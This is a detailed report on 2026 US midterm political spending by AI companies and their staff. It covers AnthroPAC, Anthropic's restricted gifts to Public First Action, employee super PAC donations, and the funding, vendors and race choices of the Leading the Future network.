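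In October, Anthropic announced a program to advise candidates in the 2028 presidential race. It hoped to help "every serious candidate and elected official, in both parties" understand AI and the case for regulating it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*). AnthroPAC's list of recipients fits that bipartisan aim, though a company seeking favors would probably choose similar recipients.

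Whatever the motive, the sums are too small to buy a vote. In the nine months after Guthrie became chair in January 2025, he raised more than three times the $851,493 he had collected in the same period of the previous election cycle, according to *PAC donations flow to new committee chairs* (Salant, 2025). AnthroPAC's $3,500 is less than 0.14% of that total. At most, a donation of that size gets a lobbyist into a fundraising event or makes a meeting easier to arrange.

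### How it compares with other technology PACs

AnthroPAC has an ordinary structure. The Hill describes the PACs of Google, Microsoft and Amazon as similar, and the same federal limits apply to all of them. These companies' PACs have long given to incumbents in both parties, especially those on committees that matter to their business. Guthrie's fundraising shows how strongly company money in general favors committee chairs.

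AnthroPAC differs from the other committees mainly in being newer. It had to wait until October 2026, when nearly all the primaries were over, to use the higher multicandidate contribution limit, which the older committees could use all year.

AnthroPAC also matters less to Anthropic's political influence than a typical corporate PAC does to its company's. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, about 200 times what AnthroPAC gave to candidates. Leading the Future spent about 40 times as much against Alex Bores as AnthroPAC gave to all 81 of its candidates.

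### What employees did with their own money

Many Anthropic employees also gave directly to candidates, and they chose very different people from those AnthroPAC supported. The largest recipients on Transformer's page are Bores, with $263,000; Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, with $202,199; and Manny Rutinel, a Colorado state legislator, with $191,863. Mallory McMorrow, who ran for the Senate in Michigan, received $63,000, and three other candidates received smaller sums. The total is about $780,000, nearly four times what AnthroPAC gave to candidates.

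All seven are Democrats, and none received money from AnthroPAC. The tracker covers only recipients connected to the fight over AI policy, so it can miss other staff donations, including gifts to Republicans in other races.

AnthroPAC supported sitting members of Congress, while most of the candidates Anthropic employees favored were not yet in Congress. Donors could also judge Bores and Wiener by the AI safety laws they had written, a record few members of Congress can match. Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher at Anthropic, gave the maximum $5,000 to AnthroPAC and $7,000 to each of five Democratic candidates. Two of the five, McMorrow and Abdul El-Sayed, were competing for the same Senate nomination.

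Much of this giving came before AnthroPAC existed. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March, worth more than $880,000 in total. "Hard money" means contributions within the legal limits, which campaigns can spend as they like. The average donor gave more than $12,500, which implies roughly 70 donors, many of whom must have supported several candidates. OpenAI employees made 162 donations worth more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors there also seemed to work on AI safety. This suggests concern about AI risk motivated many of these donors more than loyalty to Anthropic did.

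Federal records also don't include gifts to state candidates. Anthropic employees gave more than $64,000 to candidates and political committees in Massachusetts while lawmakers there were considering AI safety rules, according to *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026).

Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, moved toward the Republicans. Shultz (2026) found in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* that his few earlier federal donations all went to Democrats or to Bernie Sanders: $35 to Sanders in 2016, $250 to a Virginia candidate in 2021 and $2,900 to an Oregon candidate in 2022. In 2026 he gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, which was more than all of AnthroPAC's gifts to candidates. His wife, Michelle Valentine, began donating to Republicans in April, when Anthropic was trying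 to repair its relationship with the White House.

Brown also gave $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee, according to *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026). Other Anthropic executives and employees had supported Blackburn in June, during a difficult primary. Brown's donation arrived on September 7, a month after she won the nomination in a state Republicans were very likely to carry. A Thomas B. Brown from Anthropic, almost certainly the co-founder, also gave $25,000 to a group that recruits Republicans for local offices in Texas.

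Shultz sees the change as a convenient rebranding. The timing supports his view, because Brown had become Anthropic's main go-between with the administration. Brown may also have changed his mind about politics, as other technology executives have. But his donation to Blackburn could hardly have affected her chances, so he most likely made it to gain goodwill, just as Sam Altman most likely donated to Blackburn and Ted Cruz in 2024 to gain access.

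### Was the bipartisan promise empty?

AnthroPAC supported both parties, contrary to the prediction that it would not. It gave to more Republican candidates than Democratic ones and gave the same amount to each party's committees. Its Republican recipients included powerful politicians such as Guthrie, Emmer and Cotton.

The critics had a stronger case about Anthropic's staff. Employees gave about $780,000 of their own money to seven Democrats, more than seven times what AnthroPAC gave to 43 Republicans. A Republican could reasonably conclude that the people who fund AnthroPAC would mostly prefer Democrats to win. This preference is common among employees in the industry. Pardes and Burke of The Information found that Republicans received 15 percent of the political donations from employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta in the 2022 cycle, up from 5 percent in 2020. The PACs of such companies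 still support both parties, because their managers have to deal with whoever holds power.

Some of the figures used to attack Anthropic are much less reliable. One claim was that donations to Democrats totaled $200 million. No count of employee giving comes close. Transformer's total for the cycle is $5.29 million, including gifts to AnthroPAC and super PACs. The $200 million may be rounded up from an older figure in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*, which counted donations from investors and a board member.

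Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, gave $38 million to a super PAC that supported Kamala Harris in 2024. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, gave more than $20 million to Democrats before he joined Anthropic's board in May 2025. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested in Anthropic in 2021, a year after giving $5.6 million to support Joe Biden. These donations are some evidence of the donors' politics, but they don't show how AnthroPAC or Anthropic's employees spent money in 2026.

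After the election, Moynihan (2026) was still reporting, in *Anthropic's historic IPO will flood billions to Dems*, that Democrats had received 99.8 percent of the political donations from Anthropic's board, founders and employees, citing an analysis by the Bull Moose Project. That figure can't include 2026 donations, because if Republicans had received only 0.2 percent, Brown's $250,000 alone would mean that the whole group had given at least $125 million.

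## What could Anthropic's $40 million to Public First Action pay for?

Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in 2026, about 100 times what AnthroPAC had raised by mid-October. The company says the money may support only public education and policy work. Under that limit, it can pay for polling, events, lobbying and advertisements about AI, but not for efforts to elect or defeat a candidate. Anthropic first disclosed the limit in April, two months after its first gift. By then, many news outlets had reported that its money would help elect candidates.

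### One nonprofit and three super PACs

Brad Carson, a former Democratic representative from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican representative from Utah, founded Public First Action in November 2025, three months after Leading the Future began. A notice from the Institute for Family Studies described their plan as a bipartisan set of super PACs to counter the technology industry's $100 million campaign against AI rules. *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, a blog post by danieleth, cited the New York Times in reporting that they intended to spend between $50 million and $100 million on the 2026 elections.

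As a 501(c)(4), Public First Action does not have to disclose its donors, but the three super PACs it funds must disclose theirs. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The third super PAC, Public First, buys no campaign advertising and passes most of its money to the other two.

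In April, Carson said the nonprofit had more than $50 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. On June 30, the group announced that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* cited a person familiar with the matter who said Anthropic had given nothing since February, so that $20 million would have come from other donors. Nobody outside the group can check these totals, because a nonprofit does not publish its receipts during the year.

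If the $80 million figure is right, Anthropic had supplied about a quarter of the money by the end of June. Its second gift, in July, would have raised the total to at least $100 million and Anthropic's share to at most 40 percent. Citation Needed describes the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic, but this is doubtful, although Anthropic is its largest publicly known donor.

The other donors to the nonprofit are mostly unknown. Carson told CNBC that they included employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, but he did not name them.

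### When Anthropic disclosed the restriction

Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million on February 12. The company said Public First Action would support public education about AI and promote safeguards. It said it did not "want to sit on the sidelines," that there were few efforts to "mobilize people and politicians" who understood the stakes, and that "vast resources" had gone to political organizations on the other side. Anthropic did not mention a limit on election spending in the announcement.

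That same day, Public First Action launched an advertising campaign to support Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, and Defending Our Values PAC, part of the same network, prepared advertisements for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. One newspaper ran Birnbaum's Bloomberg report on the gift and the advertisements under the headline *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, although the gift went to a nonprofit. Axios was more careful in *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight*, which noted only that the nonprofit had ties to super PACs that planned to back candidates. A week later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that a committee "backed by Anthropic" was spending $450,000 to help Alex Bores.

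In mid-April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* corrected the earlier reporting. Transformer had asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had restricted the money "from being used to influence federal elections." Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had mentioned the restriction before, despite two months of prominent coverage that assumed there was none.

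The contractor ban suggests that Anthropic had a legal reason to restrict its gift. If its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon made it a federal contractor, the company could not lawfully have given the $20 million for advertising in congressional races. Perplexity, an AI search company that is also a government contractor, gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through a technically separate entity, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Anthropic took a safer course by restricting its gift.

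The two months of silence probably helped Public First Action. Transformer argues that the apparent backing of a very rich company made the group look like a credible rival to Leading the Future, may have attracted other donors, and gave politicians some confidence that they could support AI rules without losing their seats. There is no direct evidence that either organization kept quiet for this reason, but each could easily have corrected the reports.

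Anthropic stated the restriction more fully when it announced the second $20 million on July 21, writing that both gifts "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" at the federal, state or local level. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) described the recipient as a lobbying organization, whereas February's headline was about candidates.

The July wording is broader than the April wording, which mentioned only federal elections. Blackburn was running for a state office, so the April version would have allowed Anthropic's money to pay for the nonprofit's advertisements supporting her, while the July version would have barred using it for anything meant to help her win. Only the gift agreement would show whether Anthropic described the same terms loosely in April or tightened them later.

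Some journalists kept calling the super PACs Anthropic's even after July. In September, *What All the AI Spending in This Ohio District Race Is Really* (Houghtaling, 2026) ran under a line that described them as "backed by AI giant Anthropic." In October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) correctly distinguished the company's gifts to the nonprofit, which were barred from election use, from its chief executive's unrestricted $1 million gift to a super PAC.

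### What public education can include

An advertisement can praise a politician by name to his own voters without counting as campaign work. Earlier in 2026, Public First Action ran advertisements saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards." Transformer noted when it reported the restriction that such an advertisement does not necessarily count as political activity under tax rules, because it does not tell anyone how to vote.

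Such an advertisement can still help the politician. Viewers hear that he is a leader their state needs, and the call to action gives the message a legal purpose unrelated to voting. If the ad runs online, the nonprofit may not have to report it to the FEC.

No public information shows whether Anthropic's money paid for the Gottheimer campaign, and it is unclear whether the gift agreement would have allowed it. Read literally, a ban on influencing "the election of any candidate" is stricter than a ban on asking for votes, and could exclude an advertisement that praises a sitting congressman in an election year. But if the agreement follows the tax rules, the nonprofit could have used Anthropic's money for a series of such advertisements. Anthropic has not said which reading applies.

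Other education work has much less to do with campaigns. On July 17, four days before Anthropic's second gift, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). A project like this can change politics without mentioning a candidate. If Republican voters come to care about AI safety, supporting it becomes less risky for Republican politicians, whoever wins the next primary.

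Anthropic was open about wanting that kind of effect. In its July announcement, it called on "policymakers and candidates" to propose measures against AI risks, and said the gift was one way to make the debate more prominent. So the company could still try to change what candidates say, even though the restriction kept its money away from the choice between them.

### Can a restricted gift still help candidates?

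Critics can object that money is fungible, meaning that one dollar can replace another. Suppose a nonprofit has $30 million in unrestricted donations and plans to spend $20 million on education and $10 million on elections. If a company then gives it $20 million for education only, the nonprofit can pay for all its planned education with that gift, which frees $20 million of the unrestricted money.

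The tax rule on primary activity limits how much of that freed money can go to elections. Lawyers have usually read it to mean that a group must spend less than half its money on politics. Before the gift, the nonprofit in this example could spend just under $15 million on elections. Afterward, its budget is $50 million, so it can spend just under $25 million.

| | Before the gift | If the nonprofit shifts its budget | If it keeps its election plan |
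|---|---|---|---|
| Education | $20 million | Just over $25 million | $40 million |
| Elections | $10 million | Just under $25 million | $10 million |
| Total | $30 million | $50 million | $50 million |

In the middle column, Anthropic's gift pays only for education but still adds almost $15 million to election spending. It replaces unrestricted money, which the group can then spend on elections, and it raises the limit on election spending under the tax rule.

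But a restricted gift frees money only if the nonprofit would otherwise have paid for the same education itself. If the gift pays for projects that would not otherwise have existed, candidates gain nothing. Public First Action's $15 million conservative project might be such a case, or the group might have paid for it anyway.

Based on the available figures, Public First Action probably did not need Anthropic's money to pay for its known election work. By September 30, it had given about $24.3 million to its three super PACs and $2 million to another group that was active in a Colorado primary, for a total of about $26.3 million. Donors other than Anthropic had given it about $60 million by the end of June. The election spending was less than half of that, so the group could probably also have met the tax rule without Anthropic.

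This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic secretly financed the network's campaigns, but the company's gifts could still have had a smaller effect on election spending. Without them, Public First Action might have spent less on elections instead of cutting its education work or raising more elsewhere. The calculation also relies on the group's own fundraising total and leaves out advertisements the nonprofit bought directly, such as those for Blackburn, because their cost is unknown.

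Before Anthropic's announcement, Public First Action had sent its super PACs only $50,000. It sent them $5.5 million between February 17 and 24, by Citation Needed's dates, less than two weeks after the announcement. A large new gift could have given the group the confidence to spend its other money. The primary calendar could also explain the timing. Texas and North Carolina, where the super PACs were active, held their primaries in early March, so the group had to move money in February to compete there.

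Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among donors that gave more than $180 million "in an open effort to elect candidates." That wording goes too far for Anthropic's own $40 million, because the company stated a different purpose. Whether the gifts still helped candidates depends on what Public First Action would have done without them.

Public records cannot settle that point. FEC reports show when the nonprofit paid its super PACs and how much. Its 2026 tax return should eventually give totals for political and other spending. An auditor with access to the books could check whether Anthropic's money stayed out of the election account, but an audit would not show how the group would have divided its budget without that $40 million.

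### Who paid for the campaign advertising?

The super PACs' own accounts are public. The figures below come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), including its page *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). They cover receipts through September 30 and advertising up to the start of December.

| Super PAC | Total raised | From the nonprofit | From the Public First super PAC | Independent expenditures |
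|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $20.74 million | $15.40 million | $4.05 million | $18.49 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC | $8.41 million | $7.94 million | $0.30 million | $7.88 million |
| Public First | $4.91 million | $1.00 million | – | None |

Adding up the totals in the first column would double-count money that passed through the Public First super PAC. Without that double counting, the three committees raised about $29.7 million, more than 80 percent of it from the nonprofit.

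The two super PACs that bought advertising spent about $26.4 million on it, roughly half the lowest figure in the founders' original plan. The group's fundraising reached the planned range, so lack of money was not the only reason for the shortfall. Restrictions on gifts and the tax rule on political activity may have limited spending, or the founders may have changed their minds.

If Anthropic's restriction worked as described, the public does not know who supplied the $24.3 million that came from the nonprofit. Transformer argued in April, when the sum was at least $5.5 million, that the transfers must have come from undisclosed donors, because Anthropic was the only disclosed donor and its money could not go to elections. Public First Action declined to comment on its donors.

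This is awkward for a group that lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000 to the Public First super PAC under his own name, told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard." The practice is legal and common, but the side favoring light regulation was more open about its donors. Leading the Future's super PACs named all their donors, although the network also funded a nonprofit, Build American AI, whose other donors remain private.

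Transparency rules on model testing are meant to prevent accidents and misuse, while campaign disclosure is meant to prevent corruption and help voters judge what they hear. A donor could reasonably care more about preventing accidents and misuse. But Public First Action's criticism that Leading the Future hides its real aims is less persuasive because Public First Action hides most of its own funders.

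### What Anthropic's employees gave to super PACs

Anthropic's restriction does not apply to its staff. The Public First super PAC received $3,410,150 from April to June, according to Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). Six people from Anthropic gave $3,154,900 of it, or about 93 percent:

| Donor | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | $1,000,000 | May 4 |
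| Peter Lofgren | $999,900 | June 8 |
| Jan Leike | $400,000 | June 8 |
| Nicholas Joseph | $250,000 | June 10 |
| Shauna Kravec | $500,000 | June 11 |
| Adam Jermyn | $5,000 | June 22 |

Almost all the rest came from Kate Woolverton, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who gave $250,000.

The super PAC gave $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the same three months. The largest transfer, $2 million, came on June 12, the day after Kravec's gift and less than two weeks before the primary in which Bores was running. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent most of its money on him. The employees' gifts could therefore help pay for that spending, which Anthropic said its own gifts could not do.

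Leike also gave $100,000 to each of the two partisan super PACs, and Lofgren gave $5,000 to the Republican one. These gifts brought the total from Anthropic staff to about $3.36 million by September 30. That is nearly 17 times what AnthroPAC gave to candidates, but only about 11 percent of what the network's three super PACs raised.

New York voters could not see most of these names before the primary because the committee did not file its report until July 15, about three weeks after the vote and more than two months after Amodei's gift. On July 16, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) noted that the super PAC could spend his money for or against any politician.

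Amodei's donation was personal, as were those that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made to Leading the Future. The same standard should apply to both men when deciding whether to treat their donations as company money. Both run companies that the resulting laws would govern. The line between personal and company giving is less clear at Anthropic in one respect, because the company and its chief executive gave to different parts of the same network. The company could support the education work while its staff paid for advertising.

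### A gift through Latino Victory Fund

Besides funding its own super PACs, Public First Action gave $2 million in June to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latino candidates. Latino Victory Fund spent $1 million on advertisements supporting Manny Rutinel in a Democratic primary for a Colorado House seat and another $1 million against his opponent, Shannon Bird. Neither organization disclosed the transfer before Rutinel won on June 30. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* revealed it the next day.

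Super PACs report their donors later than their advertising, so Latino Victory Fund did not have to name Public First Action until July. Voters could therefore learn who bought the ads without learning that an AI policy group had provided the money. A spokesperson for Public First Action confirmed the $2 million but said the nonprofit "did not pay for any particular expenditures" and that Latino Victory Fund chose its own ads.

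That answer may be accurate. Latino Victory Fund endorsed Rutinel in October 2025, long before it received the money, and it may have been better at reaching voters in a district that is 40 percent Latino. But it spent the same amount on the race as it was given, and its first advertisements for Rutinel did not air until June 9. The New York Times had reported that the main super PAC for House Democrats discouraged AI groups from spending in the race, which gave Public First Action another reason to avoid using its own name.

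Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, said the method is one of a range of tactics groups use to hide where money comes from. She compared it to forming a committee just before an election so that its donors stay hidden until afterward. Earlier in the year, the nonprofit had supported Scott Wiener's run for the House more openly, through a committee funded by the investor Garry Tan and other technology figures. Voters could learn of that support well before the election.

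### Smaller groups that favor safeguards

Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded by the Democratic organizers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched on June 18 with money from technology workers, labor unions and parents. It had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). Thomas said the aim was to give a "political home" to people who feared that the industry was buying elections, rather than to match Leading the Future's spending.

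The group spent $250,000 supporting Bores. It had nearly $400,000 in cash at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, so much of the $5 million had probably been promised but not yet paid. It also campaigns for workers' rights, so its program is broader than Public First Action's. In October, it began campaigning against AI-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026).

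Another group, You Can Push Back, relied on money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. It helped Bores and spent more than $976,000 to support Rutinel. With Public First Action's $2 million, outside spending in the Colorado primary by groups favoring AI safeguards reached almost $3 million, about 15 times what AnthroPAC gave to all its candidates.

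## Who funds Leading the Future, and how does it spend?

Leading the Future is the largest AI super PAC network and the main one that favors light regulation. Its lead committee registered with the FEC on August 15, 2025, about six weeks after the Senate rejected the ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Political consultants Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run Leading the Future. Moffatt co-founded the Republican firm Targeted Victory, and Vlasto worked for the New York Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Vlasto is also a spokesperson for Fairshake, the super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections.

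### A method borrowed from crypto

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* describes the network as explicitly modeled on Fairshake, which raised a very large sum, made sure politicians knew about it, and spent it through separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. According to Sledge, Fairshake punished candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules and supported allies and potential allies in both parties. Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, lost his seat in 2024 to Bernie Moreno, a Republican whom Fairshake's network supported.

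A Democrat in a primary would rather not have help from a group that also advertises for Republicans. The separate arms avoid this problem by operating as two committees with different names, each supporting only one party's candidates, although the same donors fund both.

Leading the Future's attacks are meant partly to influence politicians it doesn't target. Spending as much against every member of Congress as it spent against Alex Bores would cost more than $4 billion, but a member deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill can't know who the next target will be, and may decide that the bill isn't worth the risk. A large bank balance makes the threat more believable even if the group never spends the money.

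This method works less well when candidates don't want the group's help. In April, advocacy organizations urged a group of Democrats to reject support from Leading the Future, Axios reported. About 100 Democratic campaign staffers made a similar appeal to party leaders in September. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes any association with the group as almost poisonous to candidates by then. If that is right, the group had less to offer its allies, and candidates it opposed could campaign against its donors.

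Other industries have adopted the method. Months before Election Day, Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* counted $517 million in corporate spending on the midterms, 12 percent more than in the whole 2024 cycle.

### Four donors

Four people supplied almost all of the lead super PAC's money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million on August 22, 2025, and again on February 11, 2026. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million on September 12, 2025. These gifts make up $75 million of the $75.1 million that Citation Needed counts. The other $100,000 came from Perplexity's affiliate.

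Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026) gives a slightly higher total, $75.54 million by March 31, probably because it includes interest and other small receipts.

The affiliated super PACs raised a little money of their own. Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor, gave $500,000 to Think Big, which supports Democrats. American Mission, which supports Republicans, received $250,000 from a company that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale appears to control. Citation Needed reports that Think Big raised $5.5 million, but its list of leading donors accounts for only Conway's $500,000. The other $5 million matches a transfer from the lead super PAC, so it may be the network's own money counted twice.

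The Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, also double-counts money in a complaint it filed with the FEC in May. The complaint lists $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz as well as $25 million from each of the firm's two founders. With the Brockmans' gifts, these would bring the lead super PAC's total to $125 million, far more than it reported, so the firm's $50 million must be the founders' money.

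### What the network raised and what it announced

The publicized totals have always been much larger than the sums in federal reports.

| Period | Publicized total | Gifts in federal reports |
|---|---|---|
| Late August 2025 | $100 million "and counting" | $25 million |
| End of 2025 | More than $125 million | About $51 million |
| Spring 2026 or later | More than $140 million, including commitments | About $76 million |

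The August figure comes from a Washington Post headline that the Campaign Legal Center cites. Fox News reported the second figure, and the third comes from itbb's *The Influence Machine*. The federal column includes the known gifts to Think Big and American Mission.

Promised money explains part of the $74 million gap at the end of 2025. Leading the Future said the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. If the network also counted the founders' February gifts in advance, those gifts and the Brockmans' 2026 half would account for $50 million of the gap. The rest could be gifts to its nonprofit, Build American AI, whose donors are undisclosed.

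Fox News also reported that the network began 2026 with more than $70 million in the bank. The federal super PACs had received about $51 million by then and had already spent some of it, so at least $19 million must have been in the nonprofit or another account that FEC reports don't cover, unless the network counted money it did not yet have.

The filings are a better guide to what the network could spend on federal races than its own fundraising claims. A group that wants to frighten opponents gains from a high estimate, and journalists who repeat its claims help it frighten them. None of this shows that the network lied about its resources.

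### Brockman's second gift and OpenAI's position

The Brockmans did not make their second $25 million donation to Leading the Future. In February, the super PAC had told the New York Times to expect it by the end of March, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). In June, Brockman told OpenAI staff in a Slack message that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become. He made no public announcement, and the Times did not report the change until September 30.

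Ten days before Brockman's message, OpenAI set out its own position in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company said it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and had no employee-funded PAC. It described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal, and said it did not direct the group or have visibility into its operations. It also said that no outside political group spoke for the company.

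Public records are consistent with this account. The Campaign Legal Center names OpenAI among the companies and individuals that together gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits, but the known gifts to Leading the Future came from the Brockmans. However, OpenAI's statement does not mention gifts to political nonprofits. The company is also still involved in politics, as Yildirim reports that it is backing a new group that will work with local politicians to prevent bans on data centers.

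The Brockmans gave 25 times as much to Leading the Future as Dario Amodei gave to the rival network. But Anthropic itself gave $40 million to Public First Action, with a restriction on using the money in elections, and OpenAI has announced no comparable donation.

Many OpenAI employees were unhappy about company president Greg Brockman's donations. Some saw them as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Stan summarizes. In July, a group of employees said they would give more than $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future. Guardrails Alliance credited Brockman's reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) also describes the employees' role as decisive.

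Brockman's message supports that explanation, since it is about the effect on his colleagues. But he had already missed the March date by the time OpenAI published its statement, and in May he said he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. He may have had doubts before the dispute inside the company peaked.

In October, a Public First spokesperson said Leading the Future's "biggest backers are walking away," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That is true of the Brockmans, but Andreessen and Horowitz have given twice as much as they did, and there is no sign that Andreessen and Horowitz asked for their money back or withdrew their support. The network still had $34 million in cash in its last reports before the election.

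### Where the money goes

The lead super PAC buys no campaign advertising itself. It gave American Mission and Think Big $5 million each on December 15, 2025, and another $5 million each on February 24. Axios reported that it sent each of them $10 million more in the second quarter of 2026. These transfers total $40 million. The lead super PAC started that quarter with $51.1 million and finished it with $31.5 million, so it raised very little new money during the quarter.

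The two arms have nearly identical mission statements, except for the party they support. A third arm, American Mission Florida, works on state elections. The Campaign Legal Center found that this third arm received contributions only from Leading the Future and supported Representative Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor.

Leading the Future funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that campaigns on AI issues. In April 2026, a marketing agency using a brief from the nonprofit offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 a video to talk about China and AI, according to itbb. The agency wanted influencers with "left-of-center" audiences, and viewers would not have seen who paid for the videos. FEC reports normally don't include online work of this kind.

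The network added another super PAC, Building the Future, late in the campaign to support candidates who favor data centers. It started advertising in mid-October and spent $2.51 million to support Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) shows that the PAC had raised and spent no money by September 30, the end of the last regular reporting period before the election. The PAC did not have to report donations received after October 14 until December 3, a month after the election.

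A late start therefore kept voters from checking who had paid for at least some of the advertisements. Public First Action similarly delayed disclosure in Colorado, where its $2 million went through Latino Victory Fund. In South Carolina, though, anyone who knew that Building the Future belonged to this network could guess its main backers.

### Two companies in Delaware

American Mission and Think Big must report their donors and whom they pay. Almost all of their payments go to two Delaware companies. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept's figures, reports that American Mission has paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group since December 2025, and that Think Big has paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants. These payments total $38.7 million, so The Intercept's headline finding of more than $30 million is cautious.

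The Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to investigate these payments on May 5. It pointed out that both companies were formed on October 30, 2025, 15 days after Think Big registered. Both list a Nevada mail center as their address. Neither has a website, and neither seems to have any clients outside the network. Yet the super PACs reported paying them for work including polling, television and online advertising, mail, text messages and consulting.

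Using a middleman is not illegal in itself. Campaigns often hire a media company that pays others for filming or airtime, and the FEC does not usually require a separate entry for each subcontractor. It approved this practice in a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, where three facts mattered:

- the vendor was separate from the campaign;
- the two had negotiated their contract at arm's length, as independent businesses would;
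- the vendor expected to have other clients.

The complaint argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern fail this test and exist mainly to hide who did the work. It cites a case against Woody Jenkins, a 1996 Senate candidate. Jenkins paid for phone calls through his media company because he did not want his reports to name the actual supplier, which had links to the white supremacist David Duke. His campaign later settled with the FEC.

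Investigators in that case knew who received the money and why Jenkins had hidden it. The evidence against Leading the Future's arms is strong but circumstantial, because no public record shows who runs the two companies or whom they pay. The law is also less settled than the complaint's conclusion suggests. In a 2022 statement about President Trump's former campaign committee, three FEC commissioners said a committee must name subcontractors only when the company it pays is merely a conduit. The network could have a defense under that reading if Summit Ridge and Lantern planned campaigns or managed suppliers themselves.

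Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests why a supplier might want to stay hidden. Political firms may fear public criticism for helping the AI industry. They may also worry about working for a bipartisan network, since politicians press them to serve only one party.

The missing names matter most for enforcing the ban on coordination between campaigns and super PACs. A consultant who works for both could pass on the campaign's private plans, but outsiders can look for shared consultants only if both sides name the firms they hire. There is no evidence that Leading the Future coordinated with any candidate, but the omissions make that harder to check.

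The network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. It had earlier told Wired that its tactics were legal, according to Bot Mutiny. The FEC lacked the quorum to act on the complaint before the election, so whether the arrangement broke the law remained unresolved.

### How it chooses races

Moffatt and Vlasto say they judge candidates by their commitment to a national regulatory framework for AI that creates jobs and protects users, families and communities, Axios reported. Their spending suggests they also look for candidates who are likely to win and primaries where their money can make a difference.

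In Texas, for example, Leading the Future spent a combined $1.4 million on four Republicans in US House primaries: Jace Yarbrough, Jessica Steinmann, Chris Gober and Tom Sell. All four won or reached a runoff, according to Fox News. Just before the primary, Punchbowl News had reported that the network would spend $5 million in the state's Republican primaries. By the end of April, American Mission had reported only $4.1 million in independent expenditures nationwide, though announcing a large sum can impress candidates even if the network never spends it all.

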